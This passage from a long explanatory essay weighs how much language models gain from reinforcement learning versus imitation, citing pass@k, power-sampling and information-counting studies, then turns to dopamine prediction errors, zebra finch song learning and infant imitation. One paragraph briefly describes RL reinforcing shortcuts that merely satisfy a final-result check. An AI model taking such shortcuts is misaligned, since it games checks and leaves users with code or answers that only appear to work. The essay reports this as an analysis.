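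Imitation did better on this measure. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored above its base model throughout the pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, whereas current RLVR mostly makes it more efficient at sampling the ones it already has. This doesn't explain how the first teacher learned them. The researchers don't claim their result holds for every kind of RL, and they suggest that better exploration, more training or longer interaction with an environment might change it.

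Their perplexity measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and a few decisive tokens can have little effect on that average. They found that the base model's perplexity was about as low on the RL model's answers as on its own most typical answers, and they infer that the base model already contains the RL model's lines of reasoning. But suppose the base model gives 995 tokens of an answer a probability of 0.95 each, and the five that matter most a probability of 0.001 each. The perplexity is 1.09, barely above the 1.05 it would be if all 1,000 tokens had a probability of 0.95, yet the chance that the base model would choose all five is 10^−15.

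### Better sampling and random changes

If RL only makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescaling, which made likely answers even more likely. They report single-attempt results similar to RL's, without any training.

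This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution for each token separately. Suppose an answer starts with A with probability 0.6 or with B with probability 0.4. Answers that start with A can end in six equally likely ways, while answers that start with B can end in only one. Raising the probabilities of the first tokens to the fourth power favours A by 84% to 16%. Raising those of whole answers to the fourth power favours B by 98% to 2%, because each answer that starts with A has a probability of only 0.1. Sampling whole answers this way can avoid openings that are likely overall but lead only to unlikely answers.

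*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) suggests that sampling recovers only part of what RL adds. It applied Karan and Du's method to three base models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the method raised accuracy by 2.35 to 3.50 points, but models trained with RL still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. On AIME 2025, one base model scored 13.75% with the method and 13.33% when it always chose the most likely token. The paper attributes the rest of RL's advantage to a few decisions that the base model would not make, which an average perplexity could miss.

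*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that targeting this sharpened distribution beat sampling at a low temperature only where the base model already suited the task. It also found that modest fine-tuning towards the distribution raised pass@k, which suggests that some of the ability was already present but hard to sample.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to a pretrained model's weights many times, kept the variants that scored best on a small set of problems, and combined their answers by voting. Many of the variants beat the original model on particular tasks, and the researchers interpreted this as evidence that specialist models are common near pretrained weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) raises doubts about that explanation. It left the weights unchanged and added fixed random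 noise to the output scores. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. Selection and voting may account for much of the gain. The starting model had also already been trained as an assistant, so its score reflects that later training as well as pretraining.

### Learning when to use what is there

Other researchers have studied the networks' internal workings. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, while signals from a reasoning model determine when to activate particular reasoning behaviours in the base model. According to the paper, RL mainly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has, whereas imitating another model's reasoning teaches it new ones.

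*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction found in a base model's internal activity. Adding this direction to a reasoning model's activity made that model go back and reconsider, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model therefore had the representation but did not use it for backtracking. However, this reasoning model had learned from another model's written reasoning, so the result concerns reasoning training in general more than RL.

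Learning when to use a method can matter a great deal. A student who knows every method in a calculus textbook but can't tell which one a problem needs will fail the exam. Saying that the base model "already" had the ability leaves out much of what makes the finished model useful.

### Longer training and the 20-step objection

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA concluded, contrary to Yue, that RL can find solution paths absent from the starting model. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current model so that training could keep changing it. On some puzzles where the starting model failed every attempt, the trained model succeeded most of the time. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's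 reasoning, so the comparison doesn't start from a model that had only been pretrained.

Byrnes doubts the conclusion. Suppose a puzzle needs 20 right steps in a row, and the starting model takes each with a probability of 0.1. It solves the puzzle with a probability of 10^−20, so in practice it will fail however many times it tries. If RL raises the probability to 0.95 a step, the model succeeds about 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step. Byrnes also notes that the paper's graphs stop at 256 attempts. That many attempts reveal little on a task this long, because even a model that takes each step correctly with a probability of 0.6 has only about a 1% chance of solving the puzzle in 256 attempts.

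The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle whether RL teaches a model anything new. AlphaZero's random starting network also gave every legal move some probability, yet few people would say that AlphaZero learned nothing new. Whether a long sequence of familiar steps counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Whether RL can keep extending the tasks that a model completes matters more for forecasting what these systems will do.

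In the example, RL could not begin with the 20-step puzzle, because it would have no success to reinforce. It could begin with three-step puzzles, which the starting model solves once in a thousand attempts. If training on those raised the probability of getting each step right to 0.5, the model would solve ten-step puzzles about once in a thousand attempts. If training on the ten-step puzzles then raised the probability to 0.8, the model would solve the 20-step puzzle about 1% of the time, and RL could train on it directly. This approach needs problems of increasing length and assumes that skill on short ones carries over to longer ones.

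*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined this difficulty in somewhat newer models, including Qwen3-8B. If every attempt at a problem fails, each reward equals the group's average, so GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, all eight fail more than 99% of the time.

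To get past this, Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. They picked 20 such problems near the limit of its ability, trained the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to them, and then used RL. They did this three times. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8. So Yue's result held for ordinary RLVR, at least on mathematics, but a small amount of imitation on problems near the limit of a model's ability let RL extend what the model could solve. The teacher supplied examples of success that the model could not find alone, much as human players did for the Minecraft agent.

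NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL's longer training shrank after thousands of steps and that the model sometimes got worse. The company's next method, BroRL, increases the number of attempts per problem.

Most of these pass@k comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The leading companies don't publish the base versions of their best models, so outside researchers can't test whether the crossover at high k also appears in those models.

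### Counting the bits

In July 2026 Byrnes argued that language models still owe their abilities mostly to imitation. He granted that RL matters but considered imitation far more important. His evidence includes the experiments above and the fact that models still reason in mostly readable English. He also made two calculations about information, one of which builds on essays by Patel and by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford.

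Patel compares how much a model can learn from one example by imitation and by reward, when the answer is a single token and the model gives the right one with probability p. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In imitation, the model is shown the right token, which provides −log₂ p bits. With reward, it is told only whether its own guess was right, which provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average.

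| Probability of the right answer | Bits from imitation | Bits from reward, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Reward gives a model more information than imitation only if the model is already right more than half the time. Patel adds that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computing, so a model that began with RL would spend most of its training at the low success rates in the top rows of the table.

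Rewards also come much less often than tokens. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run. A success-or-failure reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt, and an attempt may take 10,000 tokens for a hard mathematics problem or a million for a long software task. Ord estimates that training by reward provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining.

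Byrnes calculates from estimates like these that RLVR might take half of all training compute and still supply only 0.01% of the information. He suggests that its share of the changes to the weights would be similarly small unless the learning rates were very different. This second claim is doubtful because when an attempt succeeds, the policy gradient raises the probability of every token in it, as pretraining on the same text would. One bit of reward can therefore decide the direction of an update to which thousands of tokens contribute.

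Byrnes's other calculation counts "bits of selection", the number of times training doubles the probability of success. In his invented example, imitation supplies 322 bits and RL about 10. These figures correspond to a task that a random model completes with probability 10^−100, a pretrained model with 10^−3 and a finished model with 0.9. He answers ProRL with similar reasoning. RL may raise the success rate on a 20-step puzzle from 10^−20 to 0.36, which is 65 bits, but imitation still supplies more bits because a random model is also far less likely to produce a long answer than a short one.

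As with Byrnes's similar figures from 2025, the length of the answer largely determines the result. The measure also makes nearly every improvement to a working system look small. For example, a person who solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is the same ten bits away from an expert who solves it nine times out of ten. Byrnes doesn't dispute that those ten bits matter in practice. He is explaining where most of the structure in a successful answer comes from, and the calculation is persuasive on that narrower point.

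### Why a few bits might matter most

Several readers replied to Byrnes that some bits of information are worth more than others. Some of what a model learns in pretraining is trivia, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. A general method of reasoning may take very little information to specify and still affect nearly everything the model does. One reader compared such a method to the code for a complete RL training program, which he thought would fit in about 500 lines. Ord had similarly conceded that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth little, whereas success or failure at a task nearly always matters to that task.

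In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Beren Millidge (2026) offers an explanation of why RL works even though it delivers much less information than next-token prediction. He observes that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining almost never does. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts is less effective than RL, although it gives a signal on every token. In his view, next-token prediction spreads its information over everything in the text, so the part relevant to success is hard to pick out, while all the information from RL concerns the task.

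This explanation seems right for the comparison between RL and pretraining on ordinary text, but it explains the result about a model's own successes less well. For a newly sampled successful attempt, the imitation gradient points the same way as the simplest policy gradient, so it contains the same noise. Methods such as GRPO also lower the probability of failed attempts and keep sampling new attempts from the updated model, and these differences may account for more of their advantage.

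Millidge agrees with Byrnes that RL needs a strong base. RL can make a precise change that requires only a few bits of information, but it can't teach a language from nothing. Developers therefore use "mid-training", further imitation on material that resembles the tasks they plan to reward, so that the model succeeds often enough for RL to start working. On this account, old game-playing systems needed enormous amounts of practice because reward had to teach them everything, including how to see. A person who picks up a video game in minutes already knows most of that.

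Another reader asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their training compute on RL if it added so little. A company that allocates its budget sensibly should get about the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each method. In response, Byrnes changed the heading of that part of his argument from a claim about contribution to capabilities to one about information. He thinks companies pay for RL because it makes a small change that they value highly, and because nobody knows a cheaper way to make that change in the most advanced models. A less advanced model can get it by imitating a better one.

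Returns on pretraining are also falling. One reader assumed that the loss training can still remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, in which case ten times the compute removes only about 11% of it. The spending is therefore good evidence that RL is valuable at the margin, but not that it contributes a comparable share of the whole.

The strongest reply is that reward can teach things that human text doesn't contain. Patel points out that a document may explain how to do a task without recording the thinking that would let a model correct its own mistakes or use its own unusual strengths. Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation suggests the same, because a learner's errors take it into situations its teachers never faced. Byrnes accepts that a model can't easily learn by imitation which strategy to use at each point in a long solution. He adds that AlphaZero built up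 a body of knowledge about its games by itself, whereas RLVR has so far adjusted knowledge that came from people.

### Depth without breadth

Ord explains how RL can be successful yet inefficient by distinguishing how well a system does a task from how many tasks it can do. RL can take a system far past human level on the task it practises, as it did in Go, but DeepMind's Go champion couldn't have played even noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers every subject people have written about, but progress beyond what they wrote is slower. Ord expects that as companies rely more on RL, progress on the tasks they train for will become a poorer guide to progress on other tasks.

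Patel sees this unevenness in models that excel at programming contests but still leave foreseeable bugs throughout a codebase. A check on the final result gives the same reward to a general method and to a shortcut that happens to fit the problem. The model is more likely to try the shortcut, so RL reinforces it. Longer tasks might favour the general method if shortcuts fail on them more often, but Patel isn't confident that they will.

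He contrasts this with an entrepreneur who has started several companies. Learning whether her last one succeeded gave her about one bit of information, which accounts for hardly any of what she knows. She learned from customers, employees and mistakes, most of which came with no explicit score. RLVR, as companies now practise it, includes little learning of this kind. Brains apparently learn this way all the time, through some combination of prediction and reward that neuroscientists partly understand.

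## Reward and prediction in the brain

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that the competent behaviour of brains is "determined entirely by reinforcement learning". On this view, prediction only tells the brain what its actions would lead to. Testing the view requires knowing what the brain's reward signal teaches, what the cortex learns without it, and how a learner gets from hearing a sound to making it. Some of the best evidence on the last question comes from zebra finches, because a young male learns his song by copying an adult.

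### A teaching signal in dopamine

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, computes this error from moment to moment instead of once per trial:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and V is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come at a given moment. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects V(now) by adding a fraction of δ.

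Suppose a monkey sees a light, hears a tone one second later and gets juice worth 1 a second after that. Let γ be 0.9, let each correction be half the error, and let all values start at 0. On the first trial the juice is unexpected. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the tone rises to 0.5. On the second trial the tone causes an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the error at the juice shrinks to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After long training the tone has a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9. Only the light still causes an error, because the monkey can't tell when it will come on.

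| Error when | the light appears | the tone sounds | the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| After long training | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, but no juice comes | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in the macaque midbrain fire in almost this pattern. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted a reward. These neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

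Recordings of dopamine neurons can't show whether their signal causes learning, so researchers tested this using blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food learns almost nothing about a second cue later presented with the tone, because the food no longer surprises it. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during training with both cues, and the rats learned about the second cue. Other experimenters briefly silenced the neurons, which had the same effect as a disappointing outcome. These results show that the dopamine signal causes learning, at least in these tasks.

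### Errors about things other than reward

Many dopamine neurons don't behave like the ones in the 1997 recordings. The 1997 pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. The striatum is the input region of the basal ganglia, which help select actions. Even in this pathway, dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The formula can account for this if value rises more steeply near the goal than simple discounting implies, so Dudhabhate and Costa treat it as a reason to adjust the theory.

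They think other findings may require replacing it, because dopamine also seems to help animals learn about things that have no reward value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used a task called sensory preconditioning, in which rats first learn that one neutral cue predicts a second, and only later that the second predicts a reward. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward.

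If this holds up, dopamine helps to train both the predictor and the policy. Byrnes's distinction between them would still hold, because a rat can learn which cue follows which without learning any action. But measuring dopamine would be a less useful test of his claim about imitation. A burst of dopamine while someone copies a gesture would not prove that reward was driving the copying, because it might reflect surprise about something other than reward.

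Researchers disagree about how much the standard account has to change. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either improve it significantly or abandon it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on autism therapy, says recent work has complicated the account without overturning it. Costa led the rat experiment, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the evidence against a pure reward signal comes from several laboratories.

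### What a listener's brain predicts

According to predictive coding, a prominent theory of the cortex, the brain learns by predicting its input and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. Much evidence shows that predictability affects how people process language. About 400 milliseconds after a word, the brain produces an electrical response called the N400, which is larger for an unexpected word such as "loud" in the remark about the soup. The review *Linguistics and human brain* (2026) reports that a word's surprisal, which is another name for the loss on that word, reliably predicts such responses. *Neural recordings of continuous speech reveal robust signatures of prediction* found responses to predictability at the level of sounds, words and sentences in people listening to English as a second language, as earlier work had in native speakers.

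All these responses come after the word, however, so they could reflect the effort of fitting an odd word into the sentence. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues therefore looked for activity before the word, using electrodes placed directly on the cortex while people listened to a story. They used a regression to estimate brain activity from a word's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the word. The estimates were better than chance for activity up to two seconds before the word began, and better still when the word was predictable. They concluded that the brain was activating the coming word in advance.

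*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) found the same two effects in magnetic recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The researchers then replaced the brain data with the audio of the stories. Although audio can't predict anything, the regression could still estimate the sound before a word from the word's embedding, and did so better for predictable words. This was possible because one word helps to identify its neighbours. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous one was probably "Sherlock", so an embedding of "Holmes" helps to estimate a brain's response to "Sherlock" even if the brain expected nothing. The effects in the audio remained after the researchers removed the part of each embedding that could be linearly predicted from the preceding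 word's embedding.

*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) adds that brain activity before a word does not match the brain's representation of the word once it is heard, although we would expect a match if the brain had activated the word early. Language models may also fit brain data for some reason other than the brain predicting words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed that predicting text leads models to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including whatever the brain does with them.

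Schönmann and colleagues agree that the brain predicts language, and cite the responses after word onset as evidence. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls for experiments that intervene on the brain, because fitting its activity with a regression can only reveal correlations. The listening studies also provide limited evidence about learning, because they mostly measure adults who already know the language, and a surprised response does not by itself show that the listener learned anything.

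### From forecast to speech

Even if future experiments prove that the cortex learns by minimizing the same loss as a language model, they would not settle how people produce speech, because the same loss can train either a predictor or a policy. The participants in these studies listened to thousands of words without saying any of them. A listener who strongly expects to hear "hot" can stay silent or say something unrelated.

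In 2004 Stephen Wilson and colleagues found that listening to syllables activates areas of the brain that people use to say them. But when Connie Cheung and colleagues recorded directly from the motor cortex in 2016, they found that its activity was organized by how the syllables sound during listening and by how the mouth makes them during speech. Byrnes is therefore right that perceiving a word doesn't supply the commands for saying it, although the brain's systems for hearing and producing speech are more closely connected than his contrast suggests.

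### How a young finch copies a song

A male zebra finch usually memorizes an adult's song by about 35 days of age. At around 30 days he begins producing subsong, a formless babble. From about 40 days he sings plastic song, whose recognizable syllables still vary in sound and order, and at about 90 days the song settles into its adult form. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, isolated six young males at around 47 days. The birds kept improving without a tutor to listen to, so they must have been comparing their own singing with the song they had memorized.

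Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, found a signal that this comparison produces. They studied 26 finches. A computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over a chosen syllable a little under half the times a bird sang it, so the bird heard what seemed to be its own mistake. Of 125 neurons recorded in the ventral tegmental area, 17 responded to the distortions. Their firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by an average of 77% at the moment when a distortion could have occurred but didn't.

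Most of the other neurons probably had different functions. Of the 14 that the researchers could identify as projecting to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia devoted to song, 13 responded to the mistakes. None of the responding neurons reacted when the researchers played distorted songs to a bird that wasn't singing, so they were responding to the snippet as an error in the bird's own performance, not simply as an unpleasant sound.

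In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about 50% of the time and another about 20% of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so a clean rendition is better than expected by 0.5 or 0.2. After clean renditions, the neurons' firing rose by 67% and 22%, close to that ratio. The same formula predicts a larger drop in firing when the usually clean syllable is distorted, but firing fell by about 60% in both cases. The firing of dopamine neurons in mammals also varies only weakly with the size of negative errors, perhaps because a neuron that already fires slowly has little room to fire less. The researchers explained in the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) that a bird compares its song with a prediction based on recent practice as well as with its ultimate goal.

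Kasdin and colleagues extended this to young birds without artificial distortion. They measured how close each rendition of a syllable came to the bird's adult version, relative to the previous 11 renditions. Dopamine in Area X rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Later in the day, the birds tended to sing more like the variants that had come with more dopamine. The measurements fitted an actor-critic model, in which the signal is the current quality minus a weighted average of recent quality, so a rendition that counts as a success in the first week can count as a failure a month later.

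Kasdin and colleagues say that proving dopamine's causal role in young birds will require switching it on and off for particular syllables. Experiments on adults already support such a role. Activating the dopamine input to Area X whenever a bird sings a syllable at a high pitch makes the bird raise that syllable's pitch. In the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) inhibited dopamine signalling at the start of each song sequence in adult birds, whose song gradually and severely deteriorated.

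### Where the reward comes from

The finch gets no outside reward for singing a syllable well, and he isn't born knowing his tutor's song. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Correctness is its own reward* that prediction supplies the reward. In their computer model, a network of auditory neurons learns to cancel the tutor's song, much as noise-cancelling headphones cancel a steady hum. When the bird later sings, whatever the network fails to cancel is the error. A simple RL agent trained on this error learned to reproduce real songs. One version of the model also matched the activity of neurons in adult finches quite well, including after deafening. This is only a model, in a preprint, but it shows that learning to predict can produce a reward for copying.

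The finch thus imitates through reinforcement learning. His reward depends on how well he matches a demonstration, but he can reinforce only sounds that he happens to make, so learning is slow. One bird in the 2016 experiments sang a single syllable 49,716 times in 23 days, or more than 2,000 times a day.

This supports Byrnes's third step, that imitation in animals depends on reward, but makes that step less important. If the brain rewards a close match for its own sake, an animal that copies "because he wants to" will copy as a matter of course. Motivation still seems to affect how well he copies. *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation* found that young male birds that approached their tutor more often later sang a closer copy, a relationship that accounted for 56% of the variation among 23 birds. A drug that increases dopamine's effects made young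 males approach more.

### How far this carries over to speech

Human infants also babble before they talk, and they need to hear themselves to learn to speak normally. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* that the brain network for song is similar in structure to regions that control the human voice. Kasdin and colleagues think a similar mechanism may help people learn speech, but they recorded only finches.

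The comparison between birdsong and speech works best for pronunciation. A finch takes about two months to perfect one short song, and the song has no grammar for saying anything new. A person can repeat an unfamiliar name at the first attempt, so she can't have learned that name by trial and error. Trial and error during babbling might have taught her a general mapping from sounds to mouth movements, which she then applies to the new name. If so, reward may have helped build her ability to copy sounds without being needed for each new one.

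Some of that mapping may not need reward either. If a singer aims for 650 hertz but produces 600, learning only that the note was poor would leave her to try variants, while learning that it was 50 hertz too low would tell her how to correct it. People appear to use such directional errors. When John Houde and Michael Jordan (1998) altered the vowels that people heard themselves whisper, the speakers shifted their vowels in the opposite direction. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* distinguishes this error-based learning from reinforcement. But depleting dopamine in Bengalese finches disrupted it, so the two may share some mechanisms.

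### Other links between perceiving and acting

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that ordinary association is enough to connect seeing an action with doing it. A child sees her hand close whenever she closes it, and adults often copy what she does, so the sight and the movement keep occurring together. Eventually the sight alone activates the movement. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes had people move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. After this training, seeing an index finger move prepared the muscle of the little finger more than seeing a little finger move did. The training had reversed the usual link, although nobody had rewarded the participants for this muscle response.

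This would also explain mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues in Parma discovered them in macaques in the early 1990s, and some researchers later credited them with imitation, empathy and the understanding of language. Critics such as the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok point out that macaques seldom imitate, and that people with damage to speech-producing areas can often still understand speech. Byrnes is equally dismissive of the theories others have built on these neurons. But the critics mainly dispute the larger claims, and the neurons are still evidence that perception can reach the circuits for action. Gong and colleagues note that in young zebra finches, neurons in a song-producing area called HVC respond to the tutor's song, and that this response disappears by adulthood.

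Association explains how people become able to copy, but not what stops them from copying everything they see. A person could acquire the ability without reward and still depend on reward to decide when to use it. In that case, Byrnes would be right that reward drives the decision to copy, but wrong that it produces the ability.

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, departs further from Byrnes's picture. It treats action as a prediction that the body makes true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the muscles until the sensations match. Goals are also predictions in this theory. An animal eats because it expects to be well fed, and it needs no separate reward. If this is correct, brains do turn predictions into behaviour, and they resemble language models more than Byrnes thinks.

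The theory still has to explain why Alice can expect Bob's remark without saying it herself. Friston and colleagues propose that while people observe others, the brain gives less weight to signals from their own muscles, so the mismatch doesn't trigger a movement. This weighting plays much the same role as a separate policy. Researchers have trouble distinguishing the two accounts by experiment, because they can usually redescribe a reward as a strong expectation of getting it.

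### The share that evolution supplies

Part of a finch's song is innate. In *Mind the gap*, Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but spaced them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. One class of neurons in their auditory cortex encoded the gaps and, during the learning period, fired selectively to zebra finch song. Other neurons there encoded the syllables.

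People also start with more than an empty learning algorithm, but their genes can hold only so much detail. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify the strength of each one. They can specify which regions connect, how connections change with experience, and what counts as a reward. Andrej Karpathy has compared pretraining to a crude form of evolution, since both give a learner a starting point. But pretraining also stores a great many facts, whereas evolution mostly supplies the means of learning them.

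### What is established in Byrnes's picture

Experiments firmly support the view that animals can learn what to do from dopamine error signals, and that at least one species imitates by evaluating its own attempts. They also support a division between predicting and acting, however the brain connects the two. They don't establish that skill depends entirely on reward, because directional errors and learned associations can both contribute to skill, and nobody has shown that reward underlies all of either.

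Byrnes also holds that the brain's reward function is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, regions below the cortex that regulate functions such as hunger. That is reasonable for food and pain. The finch is a harder case, because its standard of success is a learned memory, and auditory areas of the forebrain help send the resulting error to its dopamine neurons. Byrnes could answer that inborn circuits make matching that memory rewarding. This may well be true, but it is a conjecture, as is his view that human imitation always stems from reward. Researchers have not yet made recordings for human speech comparable to those from finches.

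## Studies of when people copy and how much language they need

Most of the evidence on why people copy comes from studies of what they copy and when they stop. If people imitate because they want to, as Byrnes claims, they should tend to leave out actions that serve none of their purposes, and they should copy less when copying gains them nothing from others. Psychologists can test both predictions.

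### Babies and the lamp

In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and lit a lamp with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the babies did the same. None of the babies in a control group that had not seen the action tried it.

György Gergely and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2002 with one change. Some babies saw an adult who pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the adult's hands were free, 69% of the babies copied the head touch, but only 21% did when she was holding the blanket. The researchers argued that babies copied the adult with free hands because she must have had a reason to use her head. They thought fewer babies copied her when she held the blanket because she had no choice, while the babies could use their own hands. Psychologists call this rational imitation.

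The two groups had only 13 and 14 babies, and later experiments suggest simpler explanations. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) found nearly the same difference, with 71% of babies copying the adult when her hands were free and 29% when they were full. But when the babies had first got used to seeing her in the blanket, 73% copied her even though her hands were full. The blanket may have distracted the babies who hadn't got used to it. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* also reaches this conclusion.

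Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that babies more readily copy an adult whose hands are on the table, even if each hand is holding a ball, because babies put their own hands there when they lean forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that the evidence for this idea has other explanations. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found no significant difference between visible and covered hands. Their adult gave no hint of being cold, and one of their two studies compared groups of 10 and 20, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The lamp experiments are good evidence that babies remember a strange action, but weak evidence that they work out why the adult did it.

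Other experiments are better evidence that small children attend to what a person is trying to do. In 1998 Malinda Carpenter and colleagues had an adult say "There!" after some actions and "Woops!" after others, and infants of 14 to 18 months copied the intended actions about twice as often as the accidental ones. In 1995 Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and fail. Most of the children then pulled it apart, and they did so about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. A learner trained only to match the adult's movements would have copied the failed attempt.

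### Whom a child believes

A child who hears a new word can rarely check it, so psychologists study whether she considers who said it. In the usual task, two speakers name familiar objects, and one of them gets the names wrong. Both then name an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks her what it is called. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, found that 4-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the speaker who had been right, while 3-year-olds showed no preference. Children of both ages preferred a speaker who seemed to know the answer over one who admitted ignorance.

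The younger children struggled partly because the task was too hard. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) describes a version in which the speakers kept their places, the experimenter repeated what each had said, and the children saw four familiar objects named instead of three. In this easier version, 3-year-olds also kept track of who was accurate. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020) combined 51 studies of children aged 3 to 6 and found that they favoured the knowledgeable speaker, with medium-to-large effects.

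In most of these studies, one speaker is always right and the other is always wrong. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* reports on 374 children who judged speakers that differed only in how often they were wrong. The 4-year-olds performed at chance. The 7-year-olds picked out the more accurate speaker 88% of the time and chose to ask her 80% of the time, but they accepted her new words only 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The Llama model that Slocum and colleagues trained showed a similar gap between judging a source and learning from it.

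Young children also find it hard to doubt a person when there is no one else to believe instead. In a study by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2010), an adult told 3-year-olds which cup hid a sticker and was wrong eight times in a row. Most kept believing her, although children who got the same wrong information from an arrow learned to ignore it. *Living in a digital ecology* likewise found that 3- and 4-year-olds judged robots and voice assistants by their past accuracy but generally trusted people, even those who had been wrong.

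Questioning an odd remark, as Alice does, is therefore a skill that takes years to develop. Still, a preschooler can learn from four examples that a speaker is unreliable, while the models in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment learned this only slightly from a whole training set designed to teach it.

### Steps that plainly do nothing

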